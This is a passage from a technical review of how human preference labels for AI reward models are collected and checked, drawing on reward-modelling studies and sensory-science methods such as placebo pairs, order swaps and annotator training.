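Weighting by strength added 1.2 points overall and 3.2 on Chat-Hard, while margins added nothing overall and lowered the Chat-Hard score. The overall gain is about twice the sampling error of a single score, so it is suggestive at best. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither format is clearly superior and that combining them works best because each contains information the other lacks. Their data support this, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. This is a good reason to ask for a direct comparison when two responses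 are close.

They also trained language models directly on the comparisons using direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. The binary, margin and weighted versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. These differences are well within the error margins of about three points, so the strength ratings had no detectable effect on this benchmark.

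Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that margins, weights and soft labels all depend on numbers that someone made up. Their model instead learns the thresholds between answers together with the scores. Once the model puts every training answer in the right category, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all the scores and thresholds together. To prevent this, they add a penalty on large thresholds. They also found that it helped to make the thresholds symmetric, so that "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" are equally far from zero.

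They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of two datasets and scored them on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. Averaged over the six model-dataset pairs, learned thresholds beat weights by 1.8 points on RewardBench, margins by 3.1 and soft labels by 4.7. On RM-Bench they beat the same methods by 1.8, 1.0 and 3.9 points. But across the 12 comparisons (six pairs on two benchmarks), the best of the three simpler methods beat learned thresholds in 5, once by 3.9 points.

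Each of those results comes from a single training run. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trained a similar 8-billion-parameter model thirty times with different random seeds and samples of data. Its RewardBench scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so two runs of the same method would typically differ by about three points. Given that variation, the lead over soft labels on RewardBench is probably real, but the lead over weights may be due to chance.

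On RewardBench, the model with learned thresholds made 282 errors, compared with 433 for a model trained with a plain binary loss. The average score gap on wrongly ranked pairs also fell from 3.83 to 0.50, which Afsharrad and colleagues present as a large reduction in confident mistakes. Some of that fall must come from the penalty on thresholds, which keeps all the scores small. Dividing each of these gaps by the model's typical gap would have made the comparison fairer.

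Thresholds learned together with the reward model also predict how strongly people will prefer a response. On 448 test pairs with seven possible answers, the prediction was within one level of the actual answer 72.5% of the time, compared with at most 48.7% when the thresholds were fitted to a finished model. The later fit was a poor benchmark, so this gap is not strong evidence for learning them together. Always predicting "equal" would be within one level about 55% of the time, based on the distribution of answers that Wang and colleagues report for this dataset.

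### Do close pairs benefit?

The 3.2-point gain on Chat-Hard is the most encouraging result, since a good response and a great one are at least fairly close. But Wang and colleagues did not train on the closest pairs. They first dropped the 22% of pairs whose ratings averaged zero, along with the 10% on which annotators disagreed most.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) report a separate result for responses that paraphrased each other. They asked a language model for ten votes on each training pair and converted the split into a margin, which was 0 for a 5–5 split, 0.6 for 8–2 and 1 for a unanimous vote. Three people then estimated how many out of ten users would prefer each response in 150 test pairs.

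The correlation between the reward model and those estimates rose from 0.631 to 0.652 on the 26 paraphrase pairs and from 0.640 to 0.686 on the other 124. With only 26 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.652 runs from about 0.35 to 0.83, so the increase on the paraphrase pairs is no evidence of an improvement. The method also gives little reason to expect one, because when votes split evenly, the margin is zero and the loss reduces to the plain binary loss. Training on such a pair still pushes the scores apart in the direction of its one original label, whereas a soft label of 0.5 would have pulled them together.

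To test robustness, Afsharrad and colleagues moved every strength label in the training data up or down one level at random. "Slightly better" became either a tie or "better", and a tie became a slight preference for one response or the other. The RewardBench score rose from 84.3 to 84.6, and the RM-Bench score fell from 65.4 to 64.7.

The paper attributes this to the learned thresholds absorbing a systematic bias, but labels that move up or down at random have no common shift to absorb. More likely, these benchmarks depend on the direction of a preference and its rough size. If so, they are a poor test of whether a model can tell a tie from a slight preference, and a developer who cares about close pairs needs a test set made of them, with several votes on each.

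### Inferring strength without asking for it

Strength ratings take little time, but people use them inconsistently. In ResponseRank, Kaufmann and colleagues tried to infer preference strength from response times and annotator agreement instead. People often decide faster when their preference is stronger, and annotators agree more on pairs with a clear winner. But response times also depend on how fast a person works and how long the texts are. ResponseRank therefore compares times only within a group, such as one annotator's answers on texts of similar length, and uses only their order.

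Within each group, the method ranks the comparisons from strongest to weakest. It then trains the model so that stronger preferences get wider gaps. Let s₁ to sₖ be the model's gaps in that order, each one the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The probability of the ranking is the product, over every position j, of

e^(sⱼ) / (e^(sⱼ) + … + e^(sₖ) + 1)

The 1 stands for a dummy item with a gap of zero, which always comes last, so the loss also rewards positive gaps. With a single comparison in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

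For example, an annotator decides one pair in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds. If the model gives them gaps of 1.7 and 0.5, the ranking has a probability of 0.67 × 0.62, or 0.42, and the loss is 0.87. If the gaps are swapped, the probability falls to 0.17 and the loss rises to 1.76. A binary loss would be the same in both cases.

In synthetic tests, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. Each test had only 50 training comparisons, and the response times followed the pattern the method assumes. With all 50 comparisons, ResponseRank raised accuracy from 77.7% to 82.1% when choices and times were free of noise. In the most realistic simulation, where a gradual build-up of evidence produced both the choice and the time, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 77.7%. Grouping was essential when the simulated annotators differed in speed, because ranking everyone's times together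 did worse than ignoring the times.

The language experiment used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses. The baseline was trained on one randomly chosen judgment per pair. The experiment tested the models on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, and averaged the results over thirty runs.

| Source of strength | RewardBench 2 | Difference from Bradley–Terry |
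|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 | – |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6 | +3.0 |
| "Slight" or "clear", as the annotator stated | 53.2 | +0.6 |
| Response time | 47.2 | −5.4 |
| Random order | 47.7 | −4.9 |

Ordering by response time worked no better than a random order. The recorded times included time spent answering further questions and writing a justification, which may have hidden any relation between response time and strength. Stated strength gave a gain that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). On new MultiPref pairs, stated strength looked more useful, with 73.9% accuracy against 70.9% for Bradley–Terry, but Bradley–Terry reached 74.2% when the researchers stopped its training one pass earlier.

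Agreement did help, and part of the gain came from the "Ties" category, which consists of prompts with several correct answers. This is the best sign in any of these papers that strength information helps when responses are equally good, even though the researchers had removed all tied labels from the training data. With agreement, the model matched Bradley–Terry using about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needed four judgments instead of one, so it used about 2.8 times as many judgments in all. A fairer baseline would have trained Bradley–Terry on all four votes for each pair.

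### When the labels on close pairs are wrong

Another way to find out how much close pairs matter is to reverse their labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has about 160,000 pairs. Wu then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the altered data and compared them with models trained on the original labels. The figures here are for the smaller model.

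| Labels reversed at random | Drop in accuracy | Test pairs on which the model changed its preference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Accuracy barely changes as the first 10% of a reward model's preferences flip, because most of the flips cancel out. If 11.3% of preferences flip and accuracy falls by 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs go from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Anyone auditing a reward model against an earlier version should compare both the two versions' accuracies and their choices on each pair.

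Wu also emphasises that reversing about a sixth of the labels halved the average gap in the smaller model, and reversing about a third halved it in the larger one. Random errors shrink the gap but preserve the order of the responses if there is enough data. For example, if 71% of people prefer A and 30% of labels are reversed at random, the gap shrinks from 0.9 to 0.34, but A still gets 58% of the votes. But reversing half the labels leaves no signal, and the scores of Wu's smaller model then tended to follow response length.

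Wu found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins changed the model's preference on 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as reversing a random half of all labels. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed its preference on only 23%.

Thurstone's model predicts the opposite, that reversing clear pairs should do far more harm. At a d′ of 0.25, 57% of labels are correct, and reversing them all lowers that to 43%. At a d′ of 2, the share falls from 92% to 8%. Wu doesn't explain how the margin of a pair was calculated, and pairs with a small calculated margin may not be the ones that people find hard to judge. The pattern held for both models, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one training run, but another team should repeat the experiment with pairs whose closeness is measured by repeated human votes.

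### Better labels, or fewer?

Developers often drop close pairs. According to Liu and colleagues, the Llama 3 team collected ratings at four levels of strength, merged the top two levels and discarded the rest. The memory study likewise kept only "much better" answers.

Wu's experiment suggests that the closest pairs should be kept, because reversing their labels changed the results, which wouldn't have happened if the labels contained no information. But the experiment doesn't show how much worse a model would perform without those pairs, because none of its conditions left them out.

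Wu reversed every label in the group, so the result also doesn't show that hesitant annotators do this much damage. An annotator who can't decide and guesses gets about half the labels wrong, and those errors don't consistently favor one kind of response. Labels could be consistently wrong in practice if annotators shared a habit that worked against quality, such as choosing the longer of two similar responses when the shorter one is better. More labels from the same people would then push the reward model further toward the wrong answer, and dropping the pairs would be safer than keeping them.

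How to handle close pairs depends on the kind of error in their labels. If the errors are random, close pairs are worth keeping, because even labels that are right 57% of the time add information when there are thousands of them. A soft label or an ordered-category loss prevents a single weak preference from forcing the scores far apart. Both methods, as well as a weighted loss, are easy to try on data that already includes strength ratings, although the gain may be only a point or so.

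If annotators' errors lean the same way, such as toward longer responses, changing the loss won't help. The developer has to find the habit causing the errors and remove it, or leave out the pairs it affects. Strength ratings can't reveal such a habit, because an annotator who always prefers the longer response may be confident in that preference.

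## Checking for preferences that the procedure created

Sensory scientists look for habits that distort people's choices by giving them a placebo pair, two samples of the same product, and asking which they prefer. Since the samples are the same, any pattern in the answers must come from the procedure or the people. The method needs to be adapted for AI responses because readers can see when two texts are identical.

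### Preferences between identical samples

In 1980, Ennis and Collins mailed consumers pairs of cigarettes from the same production run, one from the beginning and one from the end. The consumers compared them on qualities such as flavor, aftertaste and ease of draw, then said which they preferred. *Paired Preference Tests* (Zhang, Halim and colleagues, 2016) reports that 40% preferred one cigarette, 40% preferred the other and 20% had no preference. Ennis and Collins found nearly the same split for four brands, with 1,787 consumers in all.

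Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003) later found, in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, that the split depends on the answers people can choose from. They gave identical pairs to more than 2,000 people. When the pairs were potato chips and the answer sheet had one "no preference" option, about 30% chose it, wherever it appeared on the sheet. Korean consumers chose it less often than Americans. When the sheet had two or three "no preference" options, the share choosing one of them rose to as much as 60%.

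In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) tested potato chips, orange juice and chocolate chip cookies. Most consumers reported a preference between identical samples. Slightly fewer did so when they rated how much they liked each sample, and a six-point scale produced the fewest false preferences. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the scale's small number of categories. Two ratings are more likely to match when there are fewer categories, whatever the person thinks of the samples.

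People may report false preferences because of demand characteristics, which are cues about the answer an experimenter seems to expect. Asking which of two samples is better implies that one is better. Under Thurstone's model, people could instead be answering honestly, because two bites of the same chip produce slightly different impressions and they report the better one.

The potato chip results suggest that both explanations are partly right. In the 2-AC model, which adds a threshold for "no preference", a 30% tie rate on identical pairs implies a threshold of 0.54, and a 60% tie rate implies 1.19. The extra options more than doubled the difference people had to feel before reporting a preference, though they presumably didn't make the chips taste more alike.

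The false preferences for cigarettes were split evenly, but false preferences can also favor one option. Wu cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

### Using a placebo pair as a baseline

Answers about a real pair mix true preferences with the effects of the procedure, whereas answers about a placebo pair contain only the latter. Jeon and colleagues compare the two with a chi-squared test, which measures how far a set of counts departs from the expected counts. Here is an invented example with two drinks, A and B:

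1. Give 200 people two cups of the same drink. Suppose 90 prefer the first cup, 50 prefer the second and 60 have no preference.
2. Adjust for order. In the real test, half the people taste A first and half taste B first, so a lean towards the first cup helps both drinks equally. If nobody had a real preference, the expected split would be 70 for A, 70 for B and 60 for neither.
3. Give the real pair to 200 other people. Suppose 80 prefer A, 88 prefer B and 32 have no preference.
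4. For each answer, square the difference from the expected count and divide by the expected count. The total is 100/70 + 324/70 + 784/60 = 19.1. Anything above 5.99 counts as significant at the 5% level.

Most of the 19.1 comes from the "no preference" answers, which fell from 30% to 16%. B's lead over A is only eight votes and could easily be due to chance. Most likely, many people had real preferences but disagreed about which drink was better. The real pair's results alone would not have shown this, because all 168 people who stated a preference might have been reporting false ones.

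If the serving orders are balanced, an analyst doesn't need a placebo pair to test which drink wins. The placebo pair shows how often people normally answer "no preference", which helps to distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one, but it does this badly for close pairs. Suppose half the people favor A and half favor B, each with a d′ of 0.5, and 30% would call an identical pair a tie. The 2-AC model predicts that 28% would call the real pair a tie. Detecting that drop with 80% power would take more than 10,000 people in each group. The drop to 16% in the example would require a d′ of about 1.6 in each direction.

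The baseline contains sampling error. In their paper on placebo data, Christensen and colleagues discuss using an "identicality norm", the usual share of preferences between identical samples in a product category. They found that an earlier test based on such norms gave too many false alarms unless the norm came from a very large sample. In the example, with 200 people in each group, treating the 30% as exact would raise the false alarm rate for the "no preference" share from 5% to about 17%. With 50 people in the placebo group, the rate would be about 38%. Christensen and colleagues compared five chi-squared tests and identified two that work well at ordinary sample sizes.

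The same people can judge both pairs, but the analysis then has to account for the correlation between each person's answers. *A Thurstonian model and statistical inference* provides formulas and code for both designs.

### Trying to get rid of false preferences

A placebo pair can also serve as a screening test. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, describe removing everyone who reports a preference between identical samples, and warn that this leaves far fewer participants. Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues (2014), in *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, report that it tends to leave about 20–35% of the original group, so a company that wanted 200 usable consumers would have to recruit about 570 to 1,000.

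It isn't clear that the annotators who remain after screening are better judges. If everyone has the same threshold, passing is a matter of luck, as it is when a triangle test is used for screening. If thresholds differ, screening favors people who need to feel a large difference before they report one. They will also say "no preference" about many small but real differences, so they are poor annotators for close pairs.

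Changing the procedure reduces the number of people who must be excluded. Xia and colleagues used unusual instructions and questions to reverse the pressure to state a preference, and 80–90% of the sample then passed. Sung and colleagues also excluded fewer people when the answer options referred to buying the product instead of liking it, and they confirmed this with potato chips, milk and orange juice.

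But reversed instructions create the opposite pressure, to report no preference. Once people call more than about 78% of identical pairs ties, a three-way answer about a close pair carries less information than a forced choice. At 90%, it carries only about two thirds as much. Instructions that nearly eliminate false preferences could therefore make training labels less informative, even though they more accurately show how many people have a preference.

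Researchers have also tried adding a third or fourth sample, so that one test contains both a real comparison and an identical one. But *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests* (Yoon, Kim and Lee, 2020) confirmed that the odd sample, the one that differs from the other two, distorts people's choices even when they have almost no preference between the products. In *Duo-trio difference-preference test with two replications*, 208 consumers of a fermented milk product tended to prefer whichever sample they had matched to the reference. The researchers removed this bias by repeating the test with the other product as the reference and counting an answer that changed with the reference as "no preference".

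Lam and colleagues compared two-, three- and four-sample versions of a preference test with snack chips and fruit drinks. Fewer than 30% of consumers chose "no preference" in any version. The group favored the saltier chips and the sweeter drink every time, but individuals contradicted themselves between versions, including people who had been consistent within a version. Lam and colleagues recommend relying on the group's answers when differences are small, which a developer can't do with only one label per close pair.

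### Annotators who didn't notice a switched answer

Some developers ask annotators to explain their choices, hoping that a sensible explanation indicates a real preference. Wu tested whether it does with a method from psychology called choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose between two faces, and the experimenter secretly swapped the faces before asking people to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

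Wu recruited 50 people online to judge 20 pairs of AI responses each. In four of the 20 trials, Wu then showed annotators the response they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice, and asked why it was better. The other response was no longer visible, and nothing indicated whether the displayed text had been A or B. Annotators objected in 18 of the 200 switched trials, so 91% of the switches went unnoticed or at least unreported.

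| What the explanation referred to | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The switch itself | 18 | 9% |
| The response the annotator had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The response the annotator had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 | 35.5% |

One annotator had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the annotator praised it as "specific and accurate".

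A written explanation is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct. In 42 trials, people gave reasons for preferring a response they had just rejected, and in 71 trials the explanation was vague enough to fit either response. A reviewer who checked only whether explanations sounded plausible would have approved most of them.

The experiment reveals much less about the original choices, because the switch happened after the annotator had chosen. Wu presents it as evidence that the way developers ask for preferences helps to create them, but an annotator could have a good reason for a choice and then forget which of two unfamiliar texts it was, especially with only one of them on the screen. Many people did remember something, since among the 111 unreported switches with a specific explanation, 62% of the explanations matched the response the person had chosen rather than the one displayed.

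The 91% figure also includes people who noticed the switches and kept quiet. Two fifths of the participants showed some awareness of the switches, including nine who never objected during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that this doesn't matter in practice, because an annotator who stays silent leaves a wrong label in the data. But ordinary annotation software doesn't switch people's answers, so it stores the label they chose.

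Many of the pairs were probably close, too. The annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. If all the judgments, including those labels, were equally reliable and everyone wanted the same thing, that rate would mean each one favored the better response about 67% of the time. Someone with a slight preference has little reason to object to a switch. Wu didn't ask the annotators how strong their preferences were, so the experiment can't show whether they would have noticed more switches on pairs with a clearer difference.

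Secretly switching people's answers would be a poor routine check because it could create the preferences it is meant to detect. In an earlier experiment that Wu cites, people's later choices shifted towards faces they wrongly believed they had chosen. Showing both responses again and asking for a new choice is more informative and requires no deception.

### When filtering changes the majority

Ghafouri and colleagues propose having an annotator judge the same item later, the same item in different words, the same pair in the opposite order, or different items that involve the same value. They interpret answers that change over time as a sign of a non-attitude, and answers that change with the wording as a sign that the annotator is constructing a preference on the spot.

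Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictory ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses. One annotator rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classed 25 of them as non-attitudes. Those cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for their inconsistency.

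Their broader estimate, that 136 of 683 similar pairs had inconsistent ratings, is also hard to interpret because they matched pairs by prompt, and only 65 of the 136 involved identical responses. In the rest, the annotator may have liked one answer more than another.

The evidence on wording comes from PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to fulfil various requests. In 16.7% of comparisons between two requests that meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. However, all 281 comparisons came from just three pairs of requests.

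Removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this gap as the effect of filtering on the average, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only 6.6 points.

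One objection is that the filter may remove people with a real minority view. It measures each annotator's inconsistency as the spread of their ratings within a theme, such as privacy, divided by the spread expected from randomly grouped requests. An annotator who gives every privacy request a 40 and every self-harm request a 90 therefore counts as perfectly consistent. If another annotator rates a question about how tracking works differently from a request to track a particular person, their ratings have a wider spread within the privacy theme. The measure doesn't use repeated judgments, so it can class that person as inconsistent even if they would give exactly the same ratings tomorrow.

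The inconsistent annotators that the filter removes also tended to be more permissive. They may be careless, or they may judge each case on its details and find fewer requests harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may discard valid information, and they leave open whether it would improve a reward model. They also simulated five-person panels and compared their majority verdicts with those of panels drawn from all annotators. The verdict flipped on 17 requests when the panels came from the consistent half, and on 11 when they came from the inconsistent half. These reversals show that the choice of annotators matters, but not which majority is right.

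Repeated judgments of the same item are a safer basis for filtering, because someone who firmly holds an unpopular view will repeat it. Screening recruits by background would not replace this check, because demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency in Ghafouri and colleagues' data.

### Placebo pairs for text

Annotators can see that two texts are identical, whereas tasters can't see that two cups hold the same drink. An identical pair of texts therefore can't measure false preferences between responses that are merely similar. But it works as an attention check if annotators can choose a tie. Someone who clicks at random among three answers would pass one check a third of the time, but would pass three checks only 4% of the time.

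A few identical pairs are enough. Annotators who notice them may start looking for tricks or calling more ties. Kim and colleagues also saw occasional slight contrast effects when people judged identical and different pairs in succession, so the identical pairs should be placed at random among the others.

A better-disguised placebo is a pair of texts with the same meaning but different wording. Comparing an original with its paraphrase is risky because the paraphrase may be smoother or clumsier. A fairer method is to paraphrase one response twice with the same instructions and randomly assign the two versions to sides, so that neither has a built-in advantage.

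Annotators may still have a real preference between two paraphrases, because form matters as well as meaning. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, people's ratings of overall similarity depended mainly on meaning (a partial correlation of 0.71) but also on form (0.33). If only one paraphrase uses bullet points, an annotator can reasonably prefer either one.

Embedding similarity, a common automatic measure of how alike two texts are, misses such differences. In the same study, it had almost no correlation with whether two responses were similar in length (0.08) or in their use of headers (−0.02). Comparing responses sentence by sentence matched people's judgments of meaning better than comparing whole responses (correlations of 0.61 and 0.42). A developer could combine the sentence-level comparison with limits on differences in length, lists and headers. But the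 more closely two paraphrases match, the more easily annotators will recognize them as the same answer.

Another option is to use two responses from the same model, as in the triangle test for text. Neither should be better on average, but they can still differ a lot. In the study, which covered 18 models, two responses from the same model differed in length by 486 characters on average, compared with 1,511 for responses from different models. One response might also contain a mistake that the other avoids.

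Preferences between responses from the same model are therefore partly real. They are a suitable baseline for testing whether responses from two models differ more than responses from one model do, but they can't show whether the label on a particular pair is false.

A second annotator can help test whether a pair works as a placebo. If nothing distinguishes the two texts, two annotators will choose the same one half the time. If they agree on 58% of the pairs, and the pairs are all about equally hard, each annotator is picking the more popular text about 70% of the time. This may be because the texts differ in quality or because the annotators share a habit.

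A developer can test for a particular habit by creating pairs of responses that differ only in the relevant respect. To test for a preference for length, the developer could add sentences that repeat what a response already says. Careful readers have no reason to prefer the padded version, so a majority of votes for it would be a warning sign. If 120 of 200 independent votes went to the padded versions, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be 53% to 67%. This result would show that annotators reward padding, but they could still be right to prefer longer responses that add something useful.

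### Order swaps and delayed repeats

Putting each response on the left or right at random takes no extra work, and it lets the developer check whether annotators favor one side. Suppose annotators choose A 70% of the time when it is on the left and 55% of the time when it is on the right. Converting both figures with the 2-AFC formula gives a d′ of 0.46 in A's favor and a lean of 0.28 towards the left. If the lean were the same across the dataset, the left-hand response would win about 57.5% of the votes, which would be obvious after 400 labels. The developer should also count left-hand wins for each annotator separately, because one person's lean to the left can cancel another's to the right.

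Randomizing the sides doesn't correct individual labels, though. With a d′ of 0.25 and the same lean toward the left, raters pick the better response 65% of the time when it is on the left and 49% when it is on the right. Collecting one label in each order would balance the lean within each pair.

The two labels will often conflict on close pairs even if no labeler is biased either way. At a d′ of 0.5, two independent labels disagree 46% of the time. A developer could treat the conflicts as ties, as the fermented milk researchers did. Dropping the conflicts would be a mistake, because the better response wins 76% of the remaining pairs, which makes d′ look like almost 1.

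Showing annotators some items a second time, after a delay, measures how much each person's judgment varies. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Swapping the two responses' positions on the second showing keeps a preference for one side from looking like consistent judgment.

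The claim that 15 to 20 repeats per person are enough for a reliable estimate seems optimistic. If someone gives the same answer in 14 of 20 repeats, the 95% interval for their true rate runs from 46% to 88%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Clear pairs are better than close ones for checking annotators. A careful annotator repeats about 85% of choices at a d′ of 2 but only 54% at a d′ of 0.5, so a check made up of close pairs would flag good annotators as careless. Repeats of close pairs are useful for measuring how noisy the labels on those pairs are.

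The following table shows the results to expect from different kinds of annotator if they can choose a tie only on the identical pairs and if careful readers dislike padding.

| Annotator | Three identical pairs | Votes for the left side | Same choice after a delay, sides swapped | Votes for padded versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Fails 96% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the left | Fails | 100% | 0% | 50% |
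| Always picks the longer response | Passes | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Careful, judging clear pairs | Passes | 50% | 85% | Few |
| Careful, judging close pairs | Passes | 50% | 54% | Few |

An annotator who always picks the longer response gets a perfect score for consistency, and only the padded pairs reveal this habit. Someone who consistently misunderstands the question would pass all four checks. For example, one person may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can apply their own meaning carefully every time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend looking for such differences by interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria.

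## Preparing annotators and presenting the pair

Analyzing the labels cannot fix errors caused by annotators misunderstanding the question, so sensory scientists try to prevent such errors before a test begins. They screen people for ability, use reference samples to teach them the qualities they will judge, let them practice, and limit how much they taste in one sitting. Good preparation also makes each impression less noisy, which raises d′ without changing the samples.

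If preparation raised d′ even modestly, from 0.5 to 0.6, a 2-AFC test would need 56 judgments instead of 79 for the same power. An ideal five-point scale saves about as many judgments.

### Screening and training

*Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing* (Ares and Varela) cites a textbook estimate that about 30% of people who volunteer for a sensory panel are not sensitive or reliable enough to qualify. A developer could similarly screen annotators with pairs that have a known answer, such as a correct response and a copy with one planted error.

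Suppose half the recruits detect such errors with a d′ of 1 and half with a d′ of 0.5, and each must judge at least 14 of 20 test pairs correctly to pass. About 82% of the better group and 37% of the weaker group will pass. Those who pass would need roughly a fifth fewer judgments than an unscreened group. But the developer turns away 40% of the recruits and pays for about 34 test pairs per person hired, so screening saves money only if each hire then labels more than about 140 pairs.

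Training a tasting panel to rate specific qualities usually takes 10 to 120 hours, according to *The Challenge of Measuring Sweet Taste in Food Ingredients and Products*. The panel in *Sensory Evaluation of Effervescent Nutritional Supplements* met for an hour a week for four months. Members first learned to match reference samples to the words for each taste and smell. They then ranked four or five samples by strength, and finally scored samples on a 10-centimeter line with a reference sample at each end.

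The evidence that training sharpens perception is mixed. Ares and Varela list several studies in which trained people discriminated better and several in which they did not. The advantage appears mainly on the kinds of sample used in training, so practice on summaries may do nothing for judgments of code. This is a problem for a developer whose prompts cover many subjects. The first few sessions bring the largest gains, which suggests starting with a short course. In *Does a familiarization step influence results from a TCATA task?*, 7 to 10 minutes of practice with a list of qualities slightly improved how well consumers told samples apart, across three studies of about 100 people each.

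The forced choice takes little practice. In *Investigation Of Test Performance Over Repeated Sessions Using Signal Detection Theory*, van Hout, Hautus and Lee (2011) found that experienced assessors' d′ leveled off after two sessions in the 2-AFC but was still rising after six in the A-not-A test, which depends on a remembered standard.

### Warm-up and fatigue

In a warm-up, an assessor alternates quickly between tasting the two samples before the test to learn how they differ. O'Mahony, Thieme and Goldstein (1988), in *The Warm-up Effect as a Means of Increasing the Discriminability*, found that this improved performance in triangle tests. Asking people to describe the difference improved it slightly more. Thieme and O'Mahony (1990), in *Modifications to Sensory Difference Test Protocols*, used each person's description as the quality to compare in a 2-AFC test. This was more sensitive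 than any version of the duo-trio test they tried. People's own descriptions may work less well than a quality the researchers choose, especially if the samples are complex.

Warm-up also makes a group more uniform. Angulo, Lee and O'Mahony (2007), in *Sensory difference tests*, combined a more sensitive and a less sensitive group of judges and found significant overdispersion, the extra variance that comes from differences between people. After a warm-up raised the less sensitive group's performance, combining the groups no longer produced significant overdispersion.

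*Effect of Assessors Expertise Level on Efficiency of Warm-up for Triangle Tests* (Sauvageot, Dacremont and Ha Duyen, 2000) reports that, in experiments with orange soft drinks, warm-up helped people with moderate practice at the test, including those new to the drinks. It did not help beginners or people with long experience of both the test and the drinks. Sauvageot and colleagues think warm-up directs attention to the one way in which the samples differ.

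Warming up annotators may help only when the same difference recurs across pairs. Two settings of a speech synthesizer may differ in the same way in every clip, so a listener can warm up on a few clips and judge the rest. Two AI responses differ in a new way with each prompt, but annotators could still warm up for a named quality, such as formality, by reading a few pairs that clearly differ in it.

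Practice pairs may also make overall preferences more consistent. In *Consumer context-specific sensory acceptance tests* (Kim, Dessirier and colleagues, 2015), consumers said how much they liked products from different ranges. Among people with a more intuitive thinking style, d′ between the same two products depended on which other products were in the test, unless they had first done a "cognitive warm-up". An annotator's label on a close pair may likewise depend on the rest of the batch, which is a reason to show everyone the same spread of examples at the start.

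In *Comparison of performance in the A-Not A, 2-AFC, and same-different tests* (2007), seven judges compared two margarines under six procedures and were considerably worse at telling them apart in tests with more samples. The explanations include lingering tastes, fatigue and the longer wait between samples. Lingering tastes don't apply to text, but an annotator still has to remember the first response while reading the second. Sauvageot and Dacremont, in *Are replicate evaluations of triangle tests during a session good practice?*, found that inexperienced assessors got slightly better over a series of triangle tests and experienced ones did not. This doesn't establish a fixed limit on session length, but a developer can set one by checking whether annotators repeat their choices less often late in a session.

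### Trained panels measure and consumers choose

Lawless (2013), in *Overview of Sensory Evaluation*, describes a "central dogma" of the field, that the question determines the test and the test determines who should take it. Researchers use trained panels to measure how products differ and leave questions of liking to consumers. They are wary of asking consumers to rate a quality such as astringency, which most people have to learn from examples.

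There are two main reasons for the separation. Training teaches people to set their own tastes aside, so they no longer have the preferences of ordinary buyers. And a panel of about ten people couldn't represent a market even if training left their tastes unchanged. Ares and Varela use olive oil to show how far the two groups can differ. Experts count fusty, musty and rancid flavors as defects, but in one study most consumers liked the oil more because of them.

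The choice of annotators also affects which errors are likely. Lawless notes that a screened panel misses fewer differences than an unscreened one but finds more that most consumers would never notice. ASTM lists comparing the two groups' sensitivity as one use of d′, and a developer could make the same comparison by giving the same pairs to trained annotators and ordinary users.

Annotators for RLHF usually fall between the roles of trained panelist and consumer. The developer gives them guidelines and practice, as if they were a trained panel, and then asks them the consumer's question, "Which response is better?" Under Lawless's rule this is a mismatch. Their answers neither measure any one quality cleanly nor reflect the preferences of the people who will use the model. Some food researchers make the same mistake. A review of 179 trained panels, *Review on characteristics of trained sensory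 panels in food science*, found that 15% of papers used tests of liking, which belong in consumer studies.

A reward model needs judgments from both trained annotators and users, for different parts of its score. Users can't be relied on to notice a wrong drug dose or a bug that appears only on leap days, so annotators who know how to check accuracy should judge it. Users should judge whether a friendly opening is pleasant or irritating, since a trained annotator's opinion on that has no special authority. Trained annotators could rate named qualities, and users' choices could determine how much each quality counts.

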